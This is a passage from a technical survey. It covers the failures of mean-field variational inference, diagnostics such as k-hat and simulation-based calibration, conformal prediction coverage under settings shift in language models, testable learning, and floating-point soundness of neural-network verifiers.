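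They prove that the ratio of mean-field to exact variance averages 1 over the posterior's principal directions. In the survey example the two ratios are 0.05 and 1.95. So if the approximation is too narrow in some of these directions, it must be too wide in others. With a prior that treats all directions alike, the posterior is narrowest in the direction where the training inputs vary most, and mean-field inference overestimates the variance there. Their main theorem is that the mean-field predictive variance, averaged over the training inputs, is at least as large as the exact one. But the usual warning is correct for test inputs that point equally in all directions, for which the approximation is too narrow on average.

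The overestimate can be extreme when there are many parameters. Suppose the prior variance is 1 and all the data lie along one diagonal line, which reduces the exact variance in that direction to 0.01. With two parameters, the mean-field variance in that direction is about 0.02. With 1,024 parameters it is 0.91, so the data barely reduce the program's uncertainty. Odgers and colleagues plotted this case for 1,024 parameters and could barely tell the mean-field predictions from the prior.

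One remedy is to multiply all the variances by a *temperature* T. In the survey example, T = 0.51 corrects the variance of the difference but leaves the variance of the sum 39 times too small. Odgers and colleagues found the same conflict on real regression data. The best temperatures were below 1 for test inputs like the training data and higher, often above 1, for unusual inputs, so no single temperature suits both. The theorems cover only linear regression, although in a small experiment a neural network with 512 units per layer also gave much wider intervals than one with 16 on the same data.

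### What symmetry guarantees

The mean-field fit got the centre of the survey posterior exactly right. Margossian, Rankin and Saul (2025) prove in *Generalized Guarantees for Variational Inference* that variational inference recovers the mean exactly if the posterior has a single peak and *elliptical symmetry*, and q comes from a suitable family such as the Gaussians. Elliptical symmetry means that the density is constant on ellipses around a centre, as it is for a Gaussian. The result holds even if q treats the unknowns as independent and has much thinner tails than the posterior.

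If q can represent correlations, the correlation matrix is also exactly right. The overall scale of the variances can still be wrong by any factor, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that any interval is correct. Margossian and colleagues demonstrated this by fitting Gaussian approximations to a heavy-tailed posterior, minimising several divergences in turn. Every fit had the correct mean and correlations, but the variances differed.

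The guarantee covers every stationary point, where the gradient is zero, so the optimiser doesn't need to find the global best. This makes it more useful for practical algorithms than many theorems about exact minimisers. The conditions on the posterior are harder to check. If the posterior has two equal peaks, centring q halfway between them can be worse than any nearby choice, and if it is skewed, the estimated mean is generally wrong. Hierarchical models, which estimate many related groups together, are often symmetric in only some of their unknowns, and the theorem can then still apply to the symmetric part.

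### Errors that come from the software

So far, we have assumed that the optimiser finds the best q. In *The Curious Case of the Default Settings*, Andersen, Bersson and Broderick (2026) tested whether it does in three popular Python packages: PyMC, NumPyro and TensorFlow Probability. Their main test is about as easy as possible. It has one unknown with a Gaussian posterior, and the approximation is also Gaussian, so the best q equals the posterior and any error comes from the software.

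NumPyro, TensorFlow Probability and PyMC all estimate the gradient of the ELBO from a single random sample per step by default. In NumPyro and TensorFlow Probability, with Adam, the optimiser their tutorials recommend, the results fluctuated slightly around the correct values. In PyMC, with its default optimiser, the estimated standard deviation settled about 5% too high and stayed there for more than a million steps. Either using 100 samples per step or switching to Adam removed the bias.

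An error of 5% is minor and on the cautious side, since a nominal 95% interval would then cover about 96%. But the estimate looked stable, which is worrying because a user who waited for it to settle would have accepted it.

TensorFlow Probability had a more serious problem with a quantity that must lie between 0 and 1. A Gaussian also covers values outside this range, so the program needs a transformation that maps every real number into it. PyMC and NumPyro add one automatically, but TensorFlow Probability doesn't, and it raised no error when one was missing. The approximation drifted above 1, the ELBO became "not a number", and the package returned a meaningless fit. Andersen and colleagues call this a silent failure, although anyone who looked at the ELBO would notice it.

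The starting point can also affect the result. For a posterior with two equal peaks, NumPyro fits with different starting values found different peaks, and each missed the other. Andersen and colleagues recommend using at least 100 samples per step, the Adam optimizer and several random starts, and checking that the transformation is in place. They tested only one-dimensional problems with known answers, so they can't say how large the errors are in realistic models, but they expect the errors to be at least as large there.

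### Repairing the variances by resampling

*Variational bagging* (Fan, Ohn and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that is meant to recover the correlations between unknowns that a mean-field approximation leaves out. The method resamples the data with replacement, fits a mean-field approximation to each resampled dataset, and combines the fits into one distribution. Each fit treats the unknowns as independent, but when they are correlated, their estimated centres vary together from fit to fit, so the combined distribution includes the correlation.

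For a correct model with plenty of data, the combined covariance is the ordinary mean-field covariance plus the exact covariance. In the survey example, this gives each height a variance of 1.0975, with a covariance of 0.95. The variance of the sum becomes 4.095, close to the exact 3.9, so bagging removes the overconfidence about the sum. However, the variance of the difference rises from 0.195 to 0.295, further above the exact 0.1, so bagging increases the underconfidence about the difference. Fan and colleagues prove that, under standard conditions and in the limit of infinite data, the resulting credible regions are never overconfident, even if the model is somewhat wrong.

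The paper also suggests correcting the extra width by halving the variances and leaving the covariances alone. This is exact only when there is no correlation. In the survey example, it gives a variance of 0.549 with a covariance of 0.95, which is impossible because it implies a correlation of 1.73. Subtracting the ordinary mean-field variance of 0.0975 instead gives the correct variance of 1. The paper's main test uses a correlation of 0.5, for which halving gives a variance of 0.875 instead of 1, an error that is easy to overlook.

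In that test, the bagged regions closely matched those from MCMC when there were at least 30 resampled datasets, even with only 50 data points. This requires 30 fits instead of one, although they can run in parallel.

### Checking one fit with k-hat

A user who has already run variational inference needs to know whether this particular fit is good enough. Yao and colleagues propose a check that avoids the unknown ln p(y):

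- Draw many values of θ from the approximation q.
- For each one, compute the ratio r = p(θ, y)/q(θ).
- Fit a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest ratios.
- Report its shape parameter, called k̂ ("k-hat").

If q equals the posterior, all the ratios are the same. If q is too narrow, a few values in its tails have very large ratios, and k̂ measures how heavy the tail of the ratios' distribution is. The unknown p(y) multiplies every ratio by the same amount, so it doesn't affect k̂. Yao and colleagues treat a k̂ below 0.5 as good and one between 0.5 and 0.7 as usable. They warn that the approximation is unreliable when k̂ is above 0.7.

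The check worked well in several of the experiments. In a regression with 100 coefficients, k̂ was 0.61 when the optimiser ran until the ELBO had nearly stopped changing. It was 4.4 with the package's default stopping rule, which stopped the optimiser too early. In a model of treatment effects in eight schools, k̂ was 1.00, and rewriting the model in an equivalent form lowered it to 0.64. For a cancer classifier with 7,129 features and 72 patients, k̂ was 9.8.

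Accuracy on held-out data can be a poor measure of how good an approximation is. As Yao and colleagues increased the correlation between the inputs to a logistic regression, the approximation got worse, but its held-out predictions improved because the prediction task became easier.

For two correlated Gaussian quantities, the value that k̂ estimates is exactly their correlation. The survey posterior, with a correlation of 0.95, would fail the check. A correlation of 0.69 would just pass, even though a nominal 95% interval from the mean-field fit would cover only 84%. Yao and colleagues recommend using the ratios to reweight the samples whenever k̂ is below 0.7, which corrects most of the error, but a user who keeps the original intervals after a pass doesn't get that correction.

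The check can also miss a whole region of the posterior. Yao and colleagues describe a posterior with 80% of its probability in a narrow peak at 0 and 20% in another at 3. If q matches only one peak, the sampled ratios are constant, so k is 0, a perfect result. This happens even if q matches the smaller peak and leaves out 80% of the probability. The check can't detect the missing peak because no samples come from it. Starting the optimiser from several widely spread points is a better way to find it.

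A high k̂ doesn't always mean bad predictions. *To MCMC or not to MCMC* (2025) compared mean-field inference with MCMC in penalised regression and found no clear relationship between k̂ and relative prediction error. Higher values did go with prediction intervals that covered too much, the same direction of error as in the theorem by Odgers and colleagues. k̂ also depends on the objective used to fit the approximation. When *Challenges and Opportunities in High-dimensional Variational Inference* (2021) increased the number of dimensions from 1 to 50, k̂ stayed fairly stable for the usual KL(q‖posterior) but rose quickly for KL(posterior‖q).

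### Checking the method on simulated data

*Simulation-based calibration* tests the inference method on problems with known answers. The program draws a true value from the prior, simulates a dataset from it, runs the inference method on that dataset and draws, say, 99 values from the resulting approximation. It then counts how many of the 99 are below the true value. If the inference is exact, each count from 0 to 99 is equally likely, so over many repetitions the histogram of counts should be flat.

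If every simulated dataset gave a posterior like the one for the two hills, each hill's true height would fall outside its mean-field 95% interval 54% of the time, so the counts would pile up at both ends of the histogram. In the histogram for the difference in height, they would pile up in the middle.

A program can produce a flat histogram and still be wrong. For example, a bug might make it ignore the data and return the prior. The true value and the 99 draws then all come from the same distribution, so the histogram is flat. *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation* (Modrák, Moon and colleagues, 2022) shows that the method can detect this bug if it also compares a quantity that depends on the data, such as the likelihood, which is the probability of the simulated data given each value. The paper reports that many researchers had thought the method could never do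 this. In the paper's test, the added comparison exposed the bug after a handful of simulations.

Checking quantities individually can also miss errors in their correlation. In one experiment, two quantities had a correlation of 0.8, but the sampler drew each independently from its correct distribution. The histogram for each quantity was flat, while those for their sum, difference and product were not. The problem appeared first in the likelihood. A user who cares about a difference or a total should therefore test that quantity directly.

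Modrák and colleagues prove that, for any incorrect posterior, some test quantity would reveal the error given enough simulations. But the quantity in their proof requires the correct posterior, which the user doesn't have, and finding small errors may take a lot of computing. When the program ignored one of 20 data points, the joint likelihood of the data showed only a small discrepancy after 1,000 simulations.

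A different problem is that averaging over the prior can hide errors. An approximation can be too low for some datasets and too high for others, so that the errors cancel, or it can fail only for a rare kind of dataset that the user happens to have. In the cancer example, Yao and colleagues used a version of the check that tests only for bias. One coefficient passed because the prior was symmetric around zero and the errors averaged out, although the approximation strongly underestimated that coefficient on the actual data.

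*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) checks approximate inference by simulating from the fitted posterior instead of the prior. The method draws a parameter value from the approximate posterior for the real data, uses it to simulate new data, and fits the model again to the real and new data together. If both fits are exact, the parameter value should be a typical draw from the second fit. The paper tests this on a model with 50 groups of five observations, written in two equivalent ways. The ordinary check, which simulates from the prior, found no problem with either version even after many simulations, but the new check found errors in both. In a different model, the ordinary check found a problem that concerned datasets unlike the real one, and the new check found none.

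The new check uses the same doubtful inference method for both fits, so it could miss an error that stays consistent as data are added. Säilynoja and colleagues consider this very unlikely. Computing time is a more common obstacle, since each simulation needs a full fit. If one fit takes ten minutes, 1,000 fits take about a week on one machine.

Users can reasonably combine these methods because they miss different problems. k̂ takes little computation and checks the actual fit, but it can't detect a peak that q has missed. Simulation from the prior can, because the true values sometimes come from that peak. However, both methods compare the approximation with the posterior of the user's model. If that model describes the real data badly, even an exact posterior can give intervals that rarely contain the truth, and neither method will detect this. Methods that get their coverage from calibration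 data don't need a correct model, but they do need other conditions to hold.

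## Checking the conditions on the data and on deployment

*Conformal prediction* turns the output of any trained model into sets of possible answers, with a guarantee on how often the sets contain the correct answer, such as 90% of the time. This coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but it depends on how the developer collected the calibration data and on how the model runs after release.

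### Split conformal prediction

Suppose a clinic has a model that looks at a photograph of a rash and gives a probability to each of ten diagnoses. The clinic also has 99 *calibration* photographs with known diagnoses, which nobody used in training. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, set out the steps of *split conformal prediction*, the most widely used version. For a 90% target they are:

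1. Give each calibration photograph a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the threshold.
3. For a new photograph, score all ten diagnoses in the same way and return every diagnosis that scores no higher than the threshold.

If the threshold is 0.85, the program returns every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. For a photograph with probabilities of 60%, 25% and 10% for the top three diagnoses, it returns the first two.

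The proof assumes only that the 99 calibration photographs and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that all their orderings are equally likely. If there are no ties, the score of the new photograph's correct diagnosis is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The returned set contains the correct diagnosis exactly when that rank is between 1 and 90, which has a probability of 90/100.

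*Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) gives the same proof for n calibration cases and any target 1 − α. The threshold is the score with rank (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the coverage is at least 1 − α. If no scores are tied, the coverage is also at most 1/(n + 1) above the target. If n is too small, the guarantee is useless. With eight cases and a 90% target, the formula gives a rank of nine, but there are only eight scores, so the program has to return every diagnosis.

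The guarantee also holds for a bad model, but the sets are then useless. If the model's probabilities were random noise, the program would return about nine of the ten diagnoses for each photograph, chosen at random.

Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, and so are photographs drawn at random from a single archive. Last year's photographs and today's may not be exchangeable if, for example, a new infection has started to spread. The developer can also break exchangeability by training on the calibration photographs. The model will probably give unusually high probabilities to diagnoses it has already seen, so the threshold will be too low for new patients. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that it is enough for the training data to be independent of both the calibration data and the new case, although a weaker condition also works.

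Language models may have trained on public test questions. If a developer calibrates on half of a public benchmark and tests on the other half, the model may have seen both halves. The two halves are still exchangeable with each other, so the measured coverage will be close to 90%, but coverage on users' own questions may be much lower.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. A clinic that calibrates once keeps the same threshold for all its patients, and that threshold may cover less than 90% of new cases. With 99 calibration photographs, about 6% of thresholds cover less than 85%. With 999, the coverage typically varies by about one percentage point.

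### An average over all users

Conformal prediction guarantees *average coverage*, also called marginal coverage. If four fifths of the clinic's patients are adults with 100% coverage and the rest are children with 50% coverage, the average is 0.8 × 100% + 0.2 × 50% = 90%. The guarantee holds, but half the children get a prediction set that omits the correct diagnosis.

The simple score above makes such differences more likely. Angelopoulos and Bates note that it gives the smallest sets on average, but tends to cover hard groups too little and easy groups too much. They describe another score that adds up the probabilities of the diagnoses from most to least likely until it reaches the correct one. This score often spreads coverage more evenly, but the guarantee still holds only on average.

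A patient would prefer *conditional coverage*, which means 90% coverage for people with exactly the same features. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) examines how close a method can get to this without assumptions about the distribution. The paper considers predictions of a number, such as the change in a patient's blood pressure, and starts from a known negative result. A method that guarantees conditional coverage for every distribution must give intervals of infinite expected length at almost every value of a continuous feature. With such features, no two patients are exactly alike, so the data can't rule out that outcomes are completely different at the new patient's exact values.

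Barber and colleagues therefore try the weaker goal of guaranteeing coverage for every group that makes up at least a share δ of patients. If average coverage is 95% and δ is one tenth, all the misses could fall within one tenth of the patients, leaving that group with only 50% coverage. The simple solution is to raise average coverage to 99.5%, so that even if all the misses fall in one such group, they affect at most 5% of it.

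Their main theorem is that no method can achieve an essentially shorter expected interval length. For normally distributed errors, going from 95% to 99.5% makes the intervals about 43% wider, which some users could accept. With heavier tails or smaller groups, the intervals can widen much more. A 99.5% target also requires at least 199 calibration cases, and groups as small as 1% would require a 99.95% target and at least 1,999 cases.

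The theorem applies to a guarantee for every group, including ones nobody would think of. If the clinic chooses a few groups in advance, it can calibrate each one separately. Children's photographs are exchangeable with each other under the same conditions as before, so a threshold from 99 of them gives children 90% coverage. Twenty separate groups of that size would need 1,980 photographs. Barber and colleagues also describe a version for richer collections of groups, such as all groups of patients with similar features, with a tradeoff that depends on how complex the collection is.

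According to *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025), some newer methods improve conditional coverage in experiments but guarantee only average coverage, while others guarantee relaxed versions of conditional coverage. Users of either kind should measure coverage separately for each group that matters. As with the lender's approval rates, estimates for small groups are imprecise. With 200 held-out children, for example, the lower limit at 95% confidence is 8.7 points below the measured coverage.

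### The same model with different settings

In the cases so far, exchangeability failed only because the data changed. It can also fail when the patients and the trained model stay the same but the model runs with different settings, because conformal prediction compares scores that depend on those settings.

Two settings often change when a company deploys a language model. One is *quantization*, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits to save memory. The other is the *temperature* T, by which the program divides the model's raw outputs before turning them into probabilities. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two answers, and doubling it takes their square root. Take a question with two options where the model gives odds of 9 to 1 at T = 1:

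| Probability of the correct answer | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model prefers the correct answer | 98.8% | 90% | 75% |
| The model prefers the wrong answer | 1.2% | 10% | 25% |

Suppose the developer calibrates at temperature T = 2 and gets a threshold of 0.8, so the program returns every answer with a probability of at least 20%. At T = 2, the returned set includes the correct answer even when the model prefers the wrong one, but at T = 0.5 the same threshold excludes the correct answer in those cases. The model's first choice is the same at every temperature, so a developer who tracks accuracy would see no change.

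Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured the effect of *inference-time model shift*, their name for a change in the scores that comes from the settings rather than the data. They tested eight small language models, with up to about seven billion parameters, on four benchmarks where the model picks from a fixed list of labels. They used 12 settings, combining three number formats (16-bit, 8-bit and 4-bit) with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. They targeted 90% coverage and averaged the results over three random splits of the data.

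The largest effect was on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with up to ten options. Doula and Mühlhäuser ran the models in the 4-bit format at T = 0.5 and varied only the settings used for calibration:

| Calibration settings | Average coverage over the eight models |
|---|---|
| Same as in deployment | 0.902 |
| Different, average of the other 11 | 0.639 |
| Different, worst of the other 11 | 0.508 |

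The sets also became smaller. For Qwen2.5-7B, the average set shrank from 6.2 options with matched calibration to 3.5 with mismatched calibration, while coverage fell from 90% to 68%. Someone who saw only the sets might conclude that the model had become more certain. Detecting the drop in coverage requires correct answers to questions that the model has answered with its deployment settings.

Temperature seems to account for most of the drop on MMLU-Pro. Coverage with mismatched calibration was 0.648, almost the same as before, when Doula and Mühlhäuser kept deployment at T = 0.5 and averaged over the three number formats. It was 0.842 when they kept the 4-bit format and averaged over deployment temperatures. The drop persisted with two other ways of scoring answers, including the one that adds up probabilities.

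On other benchmarks, the mismatch often did little harm. It did the least on MobileActions, which is about choosing functions on a phone. With the same deployment settings, average coverage stayed within a few points of the target. For Phi-3-mini, it was 90.4% with matched calibration and 90.6% with the worst mismatch. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 94%, above the target. But for six of the eight models, coverage under the worst mismatch fell below 90%, to as little as 86%.

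Coverage can fall in the other direction too. On DBPedia-14, a 14-category task, Qwen2.5-7B's coverage averaged 95% when it ran at T = 0.5 with mismatched calibration. Doula and Mühlhäuser also took the worst calibration for each of the four deployment temperatures, and coverage averaged over those four cases was only 22%. The average set contained 0.22 labels, so most sets were empty.

The table of odds suggests a reason. This model is right well over 90% of the time on DBPedia-14, so the threshold depends on its correct answers, as in the first row. At a low temperature, nearly all of those answers have probabilities close to 1, so the threshold is very strict. At a higher temperature, the same answers fall short of that threshold. On MMLU-Pro, the models are wrong much more often, so the threshold depends on cases like the second row and the effect reverses. This is only a plausible explanation.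 Doula and Mühlhäuser found no ordering of the settings that predicts the harm, and they offer no theory of when it will occur.

### Calibrating for unknown settings

A developer who knows the deployment settings can calibrate with them, and recalibrate whenever they change. If the settings may vary without the developer's knowledge, one option is to pool calibration data from all of them. This guarantees coverage only on average over the same mixture of settings, so coverage can still fall short in any particular setting. On MMLU-Pro with the 4-bit format at T = 0.5, coverage was only 0.686 with pooled calibration.

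Doula and Mühlhäuser's *max-threshold* method calibrates a separate threshold for each of the 12 settings and always uses the largest. Raising the threshold can only add answers to a set, so in any of the 12 settings the set contains every answer that the setting's own threshold would have included. Coverage is therefore at least 90% in each of them.

The drawback is that the sets get larger. At T = 0.5 on MMLU-Pro, most models' sets were hardly larger than with matched calibration, because that temperature already needed one of the largest thresholds. But averaged over the four temperatures in the 4-bit format, set sizes grew from 6.2–7.8 options to 8.6–9.3, depending on the model. Coverage rose to at least 97%, but a set that rules out about one option in ten isn't much use. On DBPedia-14, the average set for Gemma-2-2B grew from 3.5 to 12 of the 14 categories.

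They also tried a method that guesses the current settings from the model's output and uses only the thresholds that seem relevant. To allow for wrong guesses, it splits the permitted 10% of misses between errors in guessing the settings and failures to include the correct answer. This method was often even more cautious, and for two of the models on MMLU-Pro it returned nearly every option.

The max-threshold guarantee covers only the settings on the list, so it excludes other temperatures, new number formats and machines that round differently. Most developers would probably do better to store the settings with the threshold and refuse to use it when the current settings don't match the stored ones. That check takes one line of code and doesn't make the sets larger.

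### Algorithms that test their own conditions

Exchangeability is a fairly weak condition. Many theorems about fast learning algorithms need a much stronger one, such as normally distributed inputs. Could the algorithm check the condition itself and refuse to answer if the check fails?

*Testing distributional assumptions of learning algorithms* (Rubinfeld and Vasilyan, 2022) studies this question for linear classifiers, also called *halfspaces*. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and outputs yes if the total exceeds a threshold. The labels may contain arbitrary errors, so even the best linear classifier may be wrong, say, 8% of the time. The goal is to find a classifier whose error is at most ε higher than the best one's. If the inputs are normally distributed, some algorithms run in time polynomial in the number of features n for any fixed ε. With no condition on the inputs,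 every known algorithm takes time exponential in n.

No finite sample is enough to test, before learning, whether the inputs are normally distributed. Suppose someone draws an enormous list of points from a normal distribution, then generates data by picking points from the list at random. The distribution of these data is as far from normal as possible in total variation, because all its probability is on a finite list. But until a point repeats, the data look exactly like normal data. For n yes-or-no features, testing whether all combinations are equally likely takes about 2^(n/2) examples, which is around 10¹⁵ for 100 features.

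Rubinfeld and Vasilyan instead ask for less. Their framework, now known as *testable learning*, pairs a learner with a test. The pair either accepts the data and outputs a classifier, or rejects the data. It must satisfy two requirements, each with high probability:

- *Soundness*: for any distribution, it doesn't accept and then output a classifier whose error is more than ε above the best.
- *Completeness*: if the inputs satisfy the stated condition, it accepts.

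Neither requirement means that the test must reject whenever the condition fails. The test may accept inputs that aren't normally distributed, provided the classifier still meets the error bound. This makes the problem much easier, because the test has to check only the properties of the normal distribution that the proof of the error bound uses.

Suppose a proof assumes a normal input with mean 0 and variance 1, but uses only the averages of x, x², x³ and x⁴, which are 0, 1, 0 and 3. Now take an input that equals √3 one time in six, −√3 one time in six, and 0 otherwise. This input is not normal, since it has only three possible values, but its four averages are the same. It should pass a test of these averages, because every step of the proof still works.

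For linear classifiers, the known algorithm fits a polynomial to the labels. When the inputs are normally distributed, this works because some low-degree polynomial is close to the best linear classifier. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan proved that such a polynomial still exists whenever the inputs' low-degree averages, or *moments*, approximately match those of a normal distribution. Two of the usual proofs depend on properties of the exact normal distribution, so Rubinfeld and Vasilyan reworked a third. Their test discards extreme inputs, estimates the moments from the rest and compares them with the normal values. If they match, the learner fits its polynomial.

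With 100 features, there are about 4.6 million moments up to degree four, which a computer can check. But the degree has to rise as ε falls, and the first method takes about n^(1/ε⁴) steps, ignoring logarithmic factors in the exponent. Other researchers later reduced this to about n^(1/ε²), which matches the best ordinary learner. Even so, with 100 features and ε = 0.1, the improved formula gives 100¹⁰⁰ steps. The result shows that testing need not make learning much slower, but it doesn't give a program that people could run at that accuracy.

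### When the test costs more than the learning

Some conditions take much more computation to test than to use. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan show this for *monotone* rules, where switching a feature from no to yes can never change the answer from yes to no. If all combinations of n features are equally likely, a known algorithm learns such rules in time roughly 2^√n for a fixed ε, but any testable learner needs time exponential in n. They prove a similar gap for convex sets with normal inputs. These results rule out a general method for adding a fast test to an existing learner.

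The same can be true of conditions on the labels. In *Testing Noise Assumptions of Learning Algorithms*, Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2025) consider data labeled by a linear classifier, with some labels then flipped at random. In the *Massart* model, the probability of a flip can vary between inputs but never exceeds a limit. When that limit is a fixed amount below one half and the inputs are normally distributed, their testable learner runs in time polynomial in both the number of features and 1/ε. Whenever it accepts, it certifies that its classifier is close to the best, even if the data don't come from the model.

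The noise condition proved hard to test is simpler. Every label is flipped with probability exactly one half, so the labels are coin flips. Learning is then trivial, because every classifier is wrong half the time. But a testable learner must accept these data, and by accepting it certifies that no linear classifier does noticeably better than the one it outputs. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient algorithm can tell coin flips apart from certain datasets with a hidden linear pattern. An efficient test that accepts the coin flips would therefore also accept some of those datasets, where its classifier is far from the best.

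Goel and colleagues suggest running the faster test first. If it accepts, the user has a certified classifier and can skip the slower method that allows for arbitrary label errors.

*Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (Lange and Qiao, 2025) proves that when a learner has to test its condition, letting it ask for the label of any input it chooses can't make it much faster than an ordinary learner that sees only random examples. Without the test, such questions can help a lot. If a rule depends on only five of 1,000 features, the learner can change one feature at a time and see whether the label changes. With only random examples, it may have to consider about eight trillion groups of five features.

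The proof uses data drawn only from inputs where random labels happen to agree with a simple rule. The labels on all other inputs are random, so querying them gives a learner no information about the rule. The learner must still either find a good classifier or detect that something is wrong with the data.

Questions can still help in other ways. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) uses them to build testable learners that always output a linear classifier or a decision tree instead of a complicated polynomial. The paper also formalizes the idea of testing only what matters. It fixes a set of yes-or-no rules and measures the largest difference between how often any rule outputs yes on the actual data and on the assumed distribution. For a decision tree that describes a group of patients, the difference is how much the group is over-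 or under-represented. The number of examples needed depends on how complex the rules are, and can be far smaller than for a full comparison of the distributions.

Low error can be hard to certify even when the learning problem is very easy. *Relatively Smart* (Dughmi and Pour, 2026) gives an example with n possible inputs, of which all but √n have the same label. If n is one million and all inputs are equally likely, a learner can look at one labelled example and predict that label for everything, with an expected error of at most about 0.2%. If the 1,000 exceptional inputs come up more often, the error can be much larger. Certifying the low error from unlabelled data takes on the order of 1,000 examples, although one labelled example was enough to learn.

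### Extensions beyond one distribution and beyond learning

A condition that requires one exact distribution is rarely realistic. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) sketches how to extend testable learning to *sub-Gaussian* data, whose extreme values are no more common than those of a suitable normal distribution. The method combines a certificate that the data are sub-Gaussian with the same kind of polynomial fit.

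In *Testable Testing*, Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to programs that check whether an unknown rule has some property, such as being monotone. Their programs can answer "accept", "reject" or "abstain". An "accept" or "reject" must be correct with high probability whatever the distribution, and the program may not abstain on the distribution it was designed for.

The number of extra queries needed to check an assumption about the data depends on the type of rule. Rules that require several conditions at once, such as "fever and cough but no rash", can need almost none. Monotone rules need far more. For these, the best programs that assume all inputs are equally likely use about √n queries, while a program that must also detect when this assumption is false needs a number that grows exponentially in n^(1/4).

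Small departures from a condition can also matter more than people expect. *Distribution-Robust Halfspace Testing* (Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues, 2026) studies how many labelled examples are needed to check whether a linear classifier fits the data at all. With n features and exactly standard normal inputs, about √n examples are enough. If the variance can differ between directions by even a small fixed percentage, the number rises to at least about n^(2/3). For one million features, ignoring constants, the increase is from 1,000 to 10,000. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues report that this surprised them, because they had expected the methods to tolerate small changes.

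### What a passed test leaves open

A testable learner can accept the data and still output a poor classifier, because the guarantee only compares that classifier with the best one of the chosen kind. If the best linear classifier is wrong 40% of the time, the learner can output one that is wrong 41% of the time. Testing it on held-out data would reveal the high error rate.

Soundness limits the probability that the test accepts *and* the classifier is bad, say to 5%, but the share of accepted classifiers that are bad can be much higher. For some distributions, the test might accept only 5% of the time, and every classifier it accepts could be bad. Trying again with fresh data until the test accepts also raises the chance of ending up with a bad classifier. If each attempt has a 5% chance of a bad acceptance, the probability of at least one in 20 independent attempts is 64%. The user should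 therefore set the number of attempts in advance and divide the permitted failure probability among them.

The theorems also assume that the examples are independent draws from a single distribution, which comparing moments doesn't check. For example, if a hospital records the same patients many times, its data may have the right moments but far fewer independent examples than the theorems require.

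Finally, the test applies to the distribution that produced the training data, and that distribution may change afterward. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan's moment test uses only inputs, so a developer can repeat it on new inputs without new labels, as one part of monitoring after release. But the correct label for an input can change while the inputs stay the same. If a new infection causes a rash that looks like an old one, the clinic's photographs will have the same moments as before, and only newly confirmed diagnoses will show that the model is wrong.

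## Checking the arithmetic: verified networks and deployed networks

Even if the data and settings are exactly what a theorem assumes, the computer still rounds its numbers. Rounding matters most for guarantees that allow no exceptions. A 90% coverage guarantee can hold despite a few wrong answers, but a single counterexample disproves a claim about every possible input. *Neural-network verifiers* are programs that try to prove claims of this second kind.

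### What a verifier proves

The usual claim is *robustness*. If a network labels an image x as a 7, the verifier tries to prove that every image within a distance ε of x also gets the label 7. Testing can't prove this because there are too many images to try. Changing each of 784 pixels by at most one grey level already gives about 10³⁷⁴ images.

A verifier returns "true", "false" or "unknown". It is *sound* if the claim holds whenever it returns "true", and *complete* if it returns "true" whenever the claim holds. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "true" is complete.

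Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Once you fix which neurons are on, the network is linear, and a computer can quickly search for a counterexample to the property being verified. But 100 neurons have about 10³⁰ possible on-off patterns. The verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

Faster verifiers calculate bounds on the output instead. The simplest method is *interval bound propagation*. For example, if a network's only input is x = 1 and ε = 0.1, the perturbed input lies between 0.9 and 1.1. Two neurons compute a = max(0, 2x − 1) and b = max(0, x − 0.5). The *margin*, the current label's score minus the other label's score, is a − b.

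1. Over this range of inputs, a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and b lies between 0.4 and 0.6.
2. The margin is therefore at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 and at most 1.2 − 0.4 = 0.8.

The margin is always positive, so the label can't change. The limits are loose because the method ignores that a and b rise together. The true margin is x − 0.5, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6. With ε = 0.2, the true margin never falls below 0.3, but the lower limit falls to −0.1. The verifier then returns "unknown", so the method is incomplete, though still sound.

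The verifier's arithmetic also has rounding errors. A verifier can account for them by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, so that the interval always contains the exact real-number answer.

### Why the order of addition matters

Standard 64-bit floating-point numbers can represent every whole number up to 2⁵³, but only the even ones just above that. Rounding downward turns 2⁵³ + 1 into 2⁵³. Evaluated from left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ therefore gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. With 32-bit numbers, the same happens at 2²⁴, or about 17 million.

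A neuron may add up thousands of products. Graphics processors (GPUs) divide such a sum among many threads and combine the partial sums, sometimes in whatever order the threads finish. The order can also depend on the software library, the type of processor and the number of images in a batch. *TAO* (2025) lists two more causes of variation between runs: merging several operations into one and scheduling work on the chip. Such variation is also one reason why the sampling and training copies of a language model give different results.

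Ten numbers can be added in about 34 million different ways, so a verifier can't check every order for a realistic neuron.

### The network on paper and the network in use

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of soundness. A verifier has *theoretical soundness* if the bounds it computes contain the output of the real-number network. It has *practical soundness* if they contain every output the deployed network could produce.

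The sum 1 + 1 + 2⁵³ shows the difference. A verifier that adds from left to right gets exactly 2⁵³ + 2, so its lower and upper limits are both that number. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ and adds 1 twice, rounding down each time, gets 2⁵³, which lies outside the verifier's interval. More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the verifier already computes the sum exactly but adds the numbers in a different order from the machine.

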